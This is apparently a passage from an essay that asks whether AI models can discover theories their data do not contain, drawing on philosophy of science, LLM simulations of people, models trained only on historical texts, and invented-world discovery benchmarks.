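Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far the distribution moves when the model changes by one unit, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best one, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the slope of the error changes when the data change. For half the squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, so the condition is that adding one ship to the forecast changes the number of arrivals by less than one.

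The harbour master can still solve the second case if she knows how skippers react. She needs the forecast that satisfies $\theta = 60 - 1.2\theta$, which is about 27. To learn how skippers react, she would have to intervene by publishing different forecasts and observing the results. A stable forecast can also lead to a bad outcome. A bank that predicts a customer will default may charge her so much interest that she does, and the prediction will then look correct in its records.

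A published tide table doesn't change the tide. In the book, Landgrebe and Smith write of a "constantly changing, evasive distribution" (quoted in the blog review *Your Book Review*, Astral Codex Ten, 2023), which describes the behaviour of skippers better than that of storms. But the harbour example also shows that a distribution can change in a regular way that a learner can sometimes discover.

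### Language models as simulated people

Language models may offer a way around the shortage of social data, because people have written a great deal about how they think and decide. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) proposes using these models as economists use *Homo economicus*, an imaginary rational person, and calls the result *Homo silicus*. A researcher describes a person and a situation to the model and asks what the person would do.

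One of their tests uses a 1986 survey about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels from 15 to 20 dollars after a snowstorm. About 82 percent of respondents called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer as people with political views from socialist to libertarian, and varied the new price. Left-wing characters objected more than right-wing ones, and larger increases drew more objections. GPT-4's training data probably included descriptions of the original survey, so the researchers also tried the question in ten other languages and with other products, such as bread before a holiday. The pattern held across the variations they tried.

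The simulated people were also more alike than real ones. In about half the combinations of price and political view, all 100 answers were the same. In another test, when the prompt said nothing about the character's values, some models shared money to make the total as large as possible, while others were selfish. Horton and colleagues, who have a financial interest in software for such simulations, say that the results still need to be confirmed with real people and recommend the simulations mainly for planning experiments.

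The strongest evidence comes from Luke Hewitt and colleagues, who in 2024 collected 70 survey experiments with about 105,000 Americans. In a typical experiment, some people read a message, others don't, and both groups answer the same question. The message's effect is the difference between the groups' average answers. GPT-4's predictions of 476 such effects correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4 was trained, so memorized results can't explain its success. GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters, although it tended to overestimate the effects.

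Ziyan Cui and colleagues got a more mixed result the same year when they repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. GPT-4's responses reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. They also often showed an effect where the original study had found none.

Success with averages is compatible with the poor results for individual lives. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 3 points on a scale of 100, while people who read the same thing differ from each other with a standard deviation of 25 points. Knowing who read the message explains less than half a percent of the variation in support. Yet with 2,500 people in each group, researchers can measure the average effect to within about

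$$25\sqrt{\frac{2}{2500}} \approx 0.7 \text{ points}$$

because individual differences mostly cancel out in a large group. A model could therefore predict every average effect correctly and be almost useless for predicting any one person's answer.

In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a model meant to predict individual choices. They built it by further training an open language model on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants who were not in its training data better than psychologists' specialised theories did. It also predicted choices well in some tasks whose story or structure differed from those in the training data.

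Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the description of some tasks with an instruction to choose a particular option, and Centaur often kept giving the answers that fitted the original task. It had apparently relied on patterns in the records instead of the instructions. This matters more for predicting what people will do when the task changes than for predicting the results of similar experiments.

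Centaur is also given a participant's earlier choices in the same experiment, which greatly improves its predictions. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues tested something harder by building "digital twins" of real people. They gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then had both the people and the twins take part in 19 new studies. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only about 0.2. A year earlier, Joon Sung Park and colleagues had reported better results with simulations based on two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. The results may differ partly because a long interview about someone's life and opinions covers many of the topics in a survey of attitudes.

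Simulated people could in principle help with the Lucas critique, since a researcher can tell them about a policy that nobody has tried. In one test by Horton and colleagues, a simulated employer who faced a new minimum wage switched to more experienced applicants, as real employers had done in a field experiment. But most successes so far have been in simulating people who answer alone within a few minutes. In the inflation example, by contrast, unemployment went back to 5 percent because millions of people revised their expectations over months as they watched prices and each other.

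## Whether a model can reach theories that its data do not contain

In the inflation example, the formula that still holds after a change of policy contains expected inflation, which the government's records don't include. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps thought of using it in the late 1960s, and Lucas built his critique on their work. The strong version of the thesis requires a model to come up with such ideas itself. Many philosophers and some AI researchers think a model can't do this by looking for patterns, because they believe people guess theories rather than derive them from data, then use data to decide which guesses to drop.

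### Where hypotheses come from

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished three kinds of inference. Suppose a basin is always full when its sluice is open. Someone who knows this rule and sees the sluice open can deduce that the basin is full. Someone who has often seen the sluice open and the basin full together can infer the rule by induction. Someone who knows the rule and finds the basin unexpectedly full can guess that the sluice is open, which would explain the full basin. Peirce called this kind of inference abduction. The guess may be wrong, since rain could have filled the basin.

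The word covers both applying a known rule and inventing a new one, which are very different achievements. The guess about the sluice relies on a rule that the guesser already knows. So does a doctor who sees spots and suspects measles, or a language model that suspects measles when somebody describes the spots to it. Newton had no rule connecting falling bodies with planets, so he had to invent one. The dispute about machines is over inventing rules, and Peirce's account does little to explain how that happens. In his summary, somebody observes a surprising fact C, notes that C would be expected if A were true, and so suspects A. As the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958, A is already in the premises, so the reasoner must have thought of it beforehand.

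Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that there is no logical method for having new ideas, only for testing them. One black swan refutes the theory that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can establish it. Popper also held that observers must first choose what to observe. When he told a class of physics students to observe carefully and write down what they saw, they asked what he wanted them to observe. The harbour gauge likewise exists only because somebody thought the height of the water was worth recording.

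Deutsch, the physicist who argued that computers can simulate any finite physical system, follows Popper and adds a standard for good guesses. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he writes that a good explanation is hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld for part of each year. A storyteller could substitute another god and another grief and explain winter equally well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, and nobody can change that detail so freely. The tilt also implies that the southern hemisphere has summer during the northern winter, which people could work out without any records from the south. Deutsch rejects the thesis because he thinks extrapolating from data isn't the way to create explanations like this. He still expects that a computer program could create them, since he thinks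 a computer can do whatever a brain can, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to write such a program.

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson argues that AI researchers have automated deduction and induction, but that nobody has a theory of abduction and combining the other two won't produce it. One of his examples is a type of puzzle in which a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the reader must decide what "it" refers to. Language models could already solve about 90 percent of a standard set of these puzzles in 2019. Larson can reply that they did so by recognising patterns. But if pattern recognition is enough to solve the puzzles, then the puzzles aren't evidence that machines lack abduction.

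### Powered flight

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg use the Wright brothers' flight of December 17, 1903 as an example. Until then, most of the evidence suggested that heavy machines couldn't fly. Lord Kelvin, the leading physicist in Britain, had declared that he had no faith in them. That October, *The New York Times* had suggested that a working machine might take one million to ten million years to develop. Nine days before the Wrights' success, Samuel Langley's expensive aircraft had fallen into the Potomac. Felin and Holweg argue that a language model trained on the texts of the time would have repeated the experts' verdict. The Wrights believed that flight was possible before the evidence supported it, and they used their theory of flight to decide which experiments to do. They divided the problem into lift, propulsion and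 steering and worked on each.

This is a good argument against a model that reports the majority opinion. But a model can also use minority opinions when asked for them, and the texts of 1903 included some useful ones. The Wrights studied Otto Lilienthal's published measurements from his gliders and Octave Chanute's survey of flying machines.

Published records could not give them reliable numbers. Engineers calculated lift with the formula

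$$L = k\,S\,V^2\,C_L$$

where $L$ is the lift in pounds, $S$ the wing area in square feet, $V$ the speed in miles per hour, $C_L$ a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle, and $k$ a constant for air. The usual value of $k$ was 0.005. The Wrights worked out from their own gliders that it was about 0.0033. For a wing of 300 square feet at 25 miles per hour with $C_L = 0.5$, the usual value promises 469 pounds of lift and the Wrights' value only 309. Langley and others had also published lower values, so a careful reader could have known that the constant was in dispute, but not which value to trust. The Wrights then built a wind tunnel and tested up to 200 model wings. Their success is therefore at least as good an argument for new experiments as for theory.

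### General relativity

A theory whose author did no experiments is a harder case for the thesis. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses one such theory, general relativity, to argue that language models cannot invent fundamental theories. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind and has helped build systems that prove theorems, does not underrate what machines can do. He maintains that they have largely mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but that neither would have produced Einstein's theory.

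In his view, induction would have failed because Newton's theory made almost no errors, so a learner that improves by reducing its prediction error would have had almost nothing to correct. Experiments had shown that different materials fall equally fast to within one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury, and astronomers attributed it to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. Deduction would have failed because it only works out what follows from premises, and Einstein needed new premises.

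He found the most important one in 1907 by imagining a man falling from a roof. The man would feel no weight, and anything he let go of would stay beside him. An apple dropped in an accelerating spaceship, meanwhile, falls just as it does on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, which he called the equivalence principle. Zahavy attributes this "jump" to Einstein's bodily sense of falling. He proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds to act in, such as DeepMind's Genie, so that a system could cut an elevator's cable and see what happens.

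Zahavy considers the objection that Einstein was compressing after all, only he was compressing the laws instead of the data. In Newton's physics a body's mass appears twice, once as its resistance to acceleration ($m_i$) and once as the strength of gravity's grip on it ($m_g$):

$$m_i\,a = m_g\,g$$

Newton's theory doesn't require the two masses to be equal. Recording their ratio to one part in a billion would take about 30 bits for each material, but a compressor could save nearly all of those bits without relativity, by adding a short clause that the two masses are always equal. Zahavy adds that replacing flat space with curved space makes a theory longer before it makes anything shorter, so a compressing system might instead patch Newton's theory by positing a planet like Vulcan. This is a serious problem for training that proceeds by small improvements. Solomonoff's ideal predictor avoids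 it by comparing complete theories, but nobody can run that predictor.

Einstein did have another kind of error to work from, though. According to special relativity, which he had published in 1905, no influence travels faster than light, but gravity in Newton's theory acts instantly at any distance. Zahavy accepts that a modern AI could plausibly find contradictions of this kind in the scientific literature, and that it could plausibly derive the equations of general relativity if given Einstein's premises. It might even avoid his worst detour. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had almost the right measure of curvature, but they dropped it because they wrongly thought it disagreed with Newton for weak gravity, which delayed the theory by two years. The only part of the discovery that Zahavy still denies to machines is the choice of premises.

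Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, question whether that choice requires anything like a body. They cite a reply by Zheng-Xin, who notes that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations without imagining any falling observers, by treating gravity as the exchange of particles. (Feynman relied on quantum field theory, which did not exist in 1915.) Their own example is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light in packets of size

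$$E = h\nu$$

where $\nu$ is the frequency of the light and $h$ a new constant. Nobody can feel an energy packet, so this example counts against Zahavy's emphasis on bodily experience.

It doesn't support their other claim, that Planck had no data to compress and was responding to an absurd prediction of infinite energy. According to most historians, he started from new measurements. In October 1900 Heinrich Rubens told him that the accepted formula for the glow of a hot body failed at long wavelengths. Planck quickly found one that fitted the whole range:

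$$u(\nu) = \frac{8\pi\nu^2}{c^3}\cdot\frac{h\nu}{e^{h\nu/kT} - 1}$$

Here $u$ is the energy at frequency $\nu$, $T$ is the temperature, $c$ is the speed of light and $k$ is a constant. He then spent about eight weeks looking for why the formula should hold, and that search led him to the packets. Finding the formula was curve fitting, which computers do well. The data therefore brought Planck much closer to a new theory than Balani and Panda suggest, although they did not supply the idea of packets.

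Balani and Panda argue that a system will abandon a rule only if its errors carry a physical penalty, and that a trained model's errors carry none. But it isn't clear why the penalty has to be physical. Planck departed from classical physics even though believing it had not made him use more energy. Balani and Panda also describe an argument that is easier to test, by Luciano Floridi and colleagues, who hold that language models have only an "abductive appearance" because their training text already contains people's explanations. If so, a model should do much worse when its training text lacks the right explanation.

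### Guessing as search

Defenders of the strong version can accept that theories begin as guesses and reply that a guess is a new combination of old ideas. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell described creative thought as blind variation followed by selection, much like evolution. Einstein already had most of the parts of general relativity. Galileo had described how objects of different weights fall at the same rate, and Bernhard Riemann had worked out the mathematics of curved spaces in 1854. On this view, Einstein made the discovery by finding which parts belong together, and a machine can try combinations too.

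A program called BACON shows how this works in a simple case. Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed it from the late 1970s. It looks for a combination of quantities that stays constant. If two quantities rise together, it tries their ratio, and if one falls as the other rises, it tries their product. From each planet's distance to the Sun $D$ and the length of its year $P$ (with the Earth's values set to 1), it produces these columns:

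| Planet | $D$ | $P$ | $D/P$ | $D^2/P$ | $D^3/P^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

Distance $D$ and the length of the year $P$ rise together, so the program divides them. The ratio $D/P$ falls as $D$ rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets $D^2/P$. This rises as $D/P$ falls, so the program multiplies these as well and gets $D^3/P^2$, which is constant. This is Kepler's third law, which took Kepler many years to find.

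Critics objected that the programmers had done the hard part by giving BACON only the two quantities that mattered. The number of combinations grows quickly as quantities are added. A thousand quantities can form about 166 million groups of three, nearly all of them worthless.

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, see this as the main difficulty. A large enough search easily produces new ideas, they write, but AI lacks the skill of judging which ones will be worth the effort of working out. The best physicists have a feel for this, but they rarely write it down as a procedure, so models have little to learn it from. Training also pushes models toward a field's consensus, whereas Einstein spent years on an idea that few colleagues thought necessary.

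Shalyt and colleagues suggest automating the search. An AI system would propose temporary axioms, algebra software would work out their consequences, and any contradiction with the data or with the other axioms would count as an error to reduce. This would turn Popper's conjectures and refutations into an algorithm, which his view allows because he did not care where guesses came from. Physicists have already automated a small part of the process, with programs that take the equations describing particles at low energies and search for higher-energy theories that would produce them. Popper's argument, if correct, shows that the data do not contain the theory, but a machine given the data might still be able to guess it.

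### Models that have read only old texts

Demis Hassabis has proposed a direct test, which became popular in 2026. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it finds general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it looks, because Einstein had published the equivalence principle in 1907 and used it in 1911 to predict that gravity bends light. The model would therefore already have the premise that Zahavy thinks machines cannot find. To test whether a model can find that premise, researchers would have to use only texts from before the 1907 paper.

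David Benrimoh of McGill University and four colleagues have proposed a more general procedure, the Einstein Test. Developers first submit the design of their system, without knowing which historical breakthrough it will be tested on. A committee then chooses the breakthrough and provides the knowledge that existed before it. The system gets an introduction to the open problems of the time. It can also request experiments, and a team of experts supplies the results if scientists of the period could have obtained them. The system passes if it arrives at a theory equivalent to the historical one or better.

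The Einstein Test allows experiments, so it does not measure learning from passive data alone. Its organisers would also find it hard to write an introduction without hindsight, since putting the right two facts side by side can reveal much of the discovery.

Nobody has run the full procedure, but several groups have trained models on old texts. Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has 3.3 billion parameters and learned from about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He gave it descriptions of experiments that classical physics can't explain. In the photoelectric effect, for example, dim blue light can knock electrons out of a metal when bright red light can't. A few of the model's answers suggested that light comes in packets, which was Einstein's explanation in 1905.

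Hla himself had doubts about these glimpses, because modern language models had shaped the model's later training and graded its answers. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes one version, which was trained further on physics texts and then rewarded, through reinforcement learning, for reasoning about such contradictions. A grader trained on text about photons may give higher scores to answers that resemble the photon theory, and training would then steer the model toward them. The prompts also contained the decisive observations, so the model didn't have to identify which facts were strange.

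*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931. Its texts are too recent for a test on general relativity, but it could be tested on later inventions such as the helicopter, the photocopier and Alan Turing's theory of computation. So far, Levine and colleagues have run a more modest test, in which they showed models of this kind a few short Python programs and asked for new ones. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved a few. All the correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. The best result was a small but real step beyond the training texts, which predate digital computers. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a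 minus.

These experiments depend on keeping later knowledge out, which is difficult. The 13-billion-parameter talkie knows some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model called TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens and measured the leakage in several such models. They asked about more than 1,700 historical events and counted how often each model showed correct knowledge of events before and after its texts end:

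| Model | Parameters | Texts end | Knows earlier events | Knows later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

These figures use a lenient standard, and if the model also had to give the right year, at most 0.1 percent of later events leaked. But a model that recalls only a fifth of what it was supposed to learn will also fail to recall most of what leaked. If leaked events are as hard to recall as earlier ones, the texts cover perhaps 1.5 to 3 percent of later events. Luo and colleagues traced some of the leakage to libraries, which sometimes file a journal under the year of its first issue. This let in material on the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, and a single physics journal misfiled the same way could spoil a test on relativity.

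If a clean model of this kind did find relativity, that would be strong evidence for the strong version of the thesis. Failure shows very little, because the models are so weak. On a set of difficult science questions for schoolchildren, where guessing gets about 25 percent right, GPT-1900 scored 23.9 percent, TypewriterLM 27.9 and talkie 35.6. A small modern model, Qwen3-4B, scored 51.6. A model that can't answer school science questions won't discover general relativity, whether or not a machine could in principle. The models trained on historical text also had far less data. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens are about 1,600 times GPT-1900's 22 billion, and scanning errors made much of the old text harder to learn from. Levine and colleagues think they can collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, which would make better tests possible, but a model trained on it would still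 have much less data than a modern one.

### Disguised history

Researchers can also separate discovery from memory by hiding from a modern model which episode of history it is looking at. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) reports a small test of an open model with 20 billion parameters on five scientific disputes, three from history and two invented. In each, the model had to choose which of two proposals reinterprets the existing theory. One dispute was between Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory, which kept the aether, an undetectable medium for light. The model chose correctly 87 percent of the time when the descriptions used the real names, but only 48 percent of the time, no better than chance, when the researchers replaced them with meaningless ones.

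*Null Controls* takes this as a sign that the model was recalling the answers instead of judging the proposals. The results only partly support that conclusion. Relativity stayed at 100 percent in disguise because its characteristic square root made it recognisable, which suggests memory. But the two invented disputes, which the model couldn't have remembered from history books, also fell, from 83 to 25 percent. Ordinary names convey meaning as well as making a famous dispute recognisable, so removing them makes a dispute harder for anyone to understand. The test had 60 trials per condition and used one fairly small model. The model also only had to recognise a new interpretation that somebody else had proposed, which is easier than thinking of one.

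### Invented worlds

Researchers can avoid the problem of memory more completely by inventing laws that have never appeared in any text. The British funding agency ARIA did this with five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships, each with about five rules unlike those on Earth. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) describes Albert, a system that Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha built to explore these worlds. Albert divides the work among several copies of a language model. One makes the first observations, another proposes hypotheses and experiments, a third chooses which to pursue, and a fourth carries them out with three to six simulated instruments. The cycle repeats for up to 24 hours.

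ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports that Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the causal world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. In ecology, genetics and physics, neither model found more than three of the five rules. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months.

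The scoring was generous. ARIA counted only the best of three runs in each world and didn't penalise wrong rules, so a system could gain by listing many guesses. Counting only the best run also raises scores, since a system with an even chance of finding each of five rules would average 2.5 per run but about 3.4 in its best of three. Even so, finding all five rules of an unfamiliar chemistry is hard to explain as repeating training data. It is evidence that language models can form and test hypotheses about laws that nobody has written down, as long as they can experiment.

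Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, let 12 models explore simulated rooms with balls and boxes, where one physical law might differ from the usual one. Unlike ARIA's system, the models were not told that there were laws to find. GPT-6 Astra found and properly supported the altered law in 16.7 percent of its runs, and the other 11 models never did.

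In one room, a steady force pushed the red ball north, but any push or throw switched the force off for a while. Astra was preparing a collision test when the red ball started moving on its own. Astra dropped the test, measured the delay before the force returned and worked out the law. In much the same situation, Gemini 3.7 Flash continued with its plan. In another room, balls swapped colours when they collided. A collision between a red and a blue ball would look the same if each ball changed to the opposite colour regardless of the other's colour, so Astra collided two red balls. Both stayed red, which ruled out the second explanation.

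When Yang and colleagues told Astra that laws might be altered and gave it a clue about each room, its success rate rose to 28.6 percent. Noticing that something is odd is therefore part of the difficulty, but Astra still failed more than two-thirds of the time when it knew what to look for. In most of its failures, it found only part of a law. For example, it would show that two red balls attract each other without finding out how the attraction depends on distance. Yang and colleagues required every condition of a law to be right, a standard that many human scientists would fail to meet on a first attempt. Claude Opus 5 matched Astra's 16.7 percent in naming the correct law, but none of its reports had adequate evidence.

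Familiar laws can also keep a model from finding the right one. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) includes a task about how much light a solution absorbs, with a hidden law more complicated than the one in textbooks. All 14 models found the textbook form, and none found the complete hidden law. On a task about gold atoms absorbing neutrons, the model with the best numerical fit added a second peak that the data didn't contain. In the orbit study, too, good predictions came with poor knowledge of the force.

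Yang's altered laws still use ordinary concepts, such as force, distance and colour. Finding that heavier balls fall more slowly requires a new rule but no new kind of quantity. Einstein's theory required physicists to change what they meant by space and time, and none of these tests requires a model to make a comparable change.

### Proofs and new frameworks

AI's most impressive new results are in mathematics. Paul Erdős conjectured that, among $n$ points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only barely faster than $n$. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by combining techniques from two fields. Anthropic's Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one can undo a transformation built from polynomials. Nobody understood at first why its construction worked, but mathematicians later derived a geometric explanation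 from it. Shalyt and colleagues cite both results as evidence that creativity is not what AI lacks. Neither result was in any training data, so they refute the claim that a language model can only repeat what people have written.

In September 2026 OpenAI also claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of water and air:

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}}{\partial t} + (\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{u} = -\frac{1}{\rho}\nabla p + \nu\nabla^2\mathbf{u}, \qquad \nabla\cdot\mathbf{u} = 0$$

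Here $\mathbf{u}$ is the velocity of the fluid, $p$ its pressure, $\rho$ its density and $\nu$ its viscosity. The open question is whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Experts outside the company need to confirm the results, which may take a long time. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for an answer to the smoothness question, waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize.

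If the claim is correct, the model would have answered a question that people had posed about equations that Claude-Louis Navier and George Stokes derived in the 19th century. Its answer would follow from accepted axioms, and a checker could in principle confirm it without observing any fluid. But no proof can settle whether those equations describe real fluids. Shalyt and colleagues point out that Lean can verify that a conclusion follows from axioms but isn't designed to reveal that the axioms need replacing.

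Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into three categories. The first is new solutions and predictions, such as AlphaFold's protein structures. The second is new equations and laws, where AI has made some contributions, including a formula for the concentration of dark matter and new expressions for how particles scatter. The third is new principles and mathematical frameworks, such as general relativity, and they know of no AI discovery of this kind. That is only weak evidence of a permanent limit, since people make such discoveries a few times a century and AI systems have been capable of research for a very short time.

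The boundary between working in a framework and creating one isn't sharp, either. In the 1830s Évariste Galois took up an old question, which equations can be solved with roots, and his answer led to the theory of groups, which physicists now use to classify particles. Other new concepts in physics came from conflicts between accepted theories and known facts. *Null Controls* lists several from particle physics. For example, theorists proposed the charm quark in 1970 because without it their equations predicted certain particle decays that experiments hardly ever found. Adding this fourth quark cancelled the terms that predicted those decays, and experimenters discovered a particle containing it in 1974. A machine that is very good at mathematics could probably calculate those terms and confirm that a fourth quark cancels them, but it would also have to think of adding a quark, out of all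 the changes it could make to the theory.
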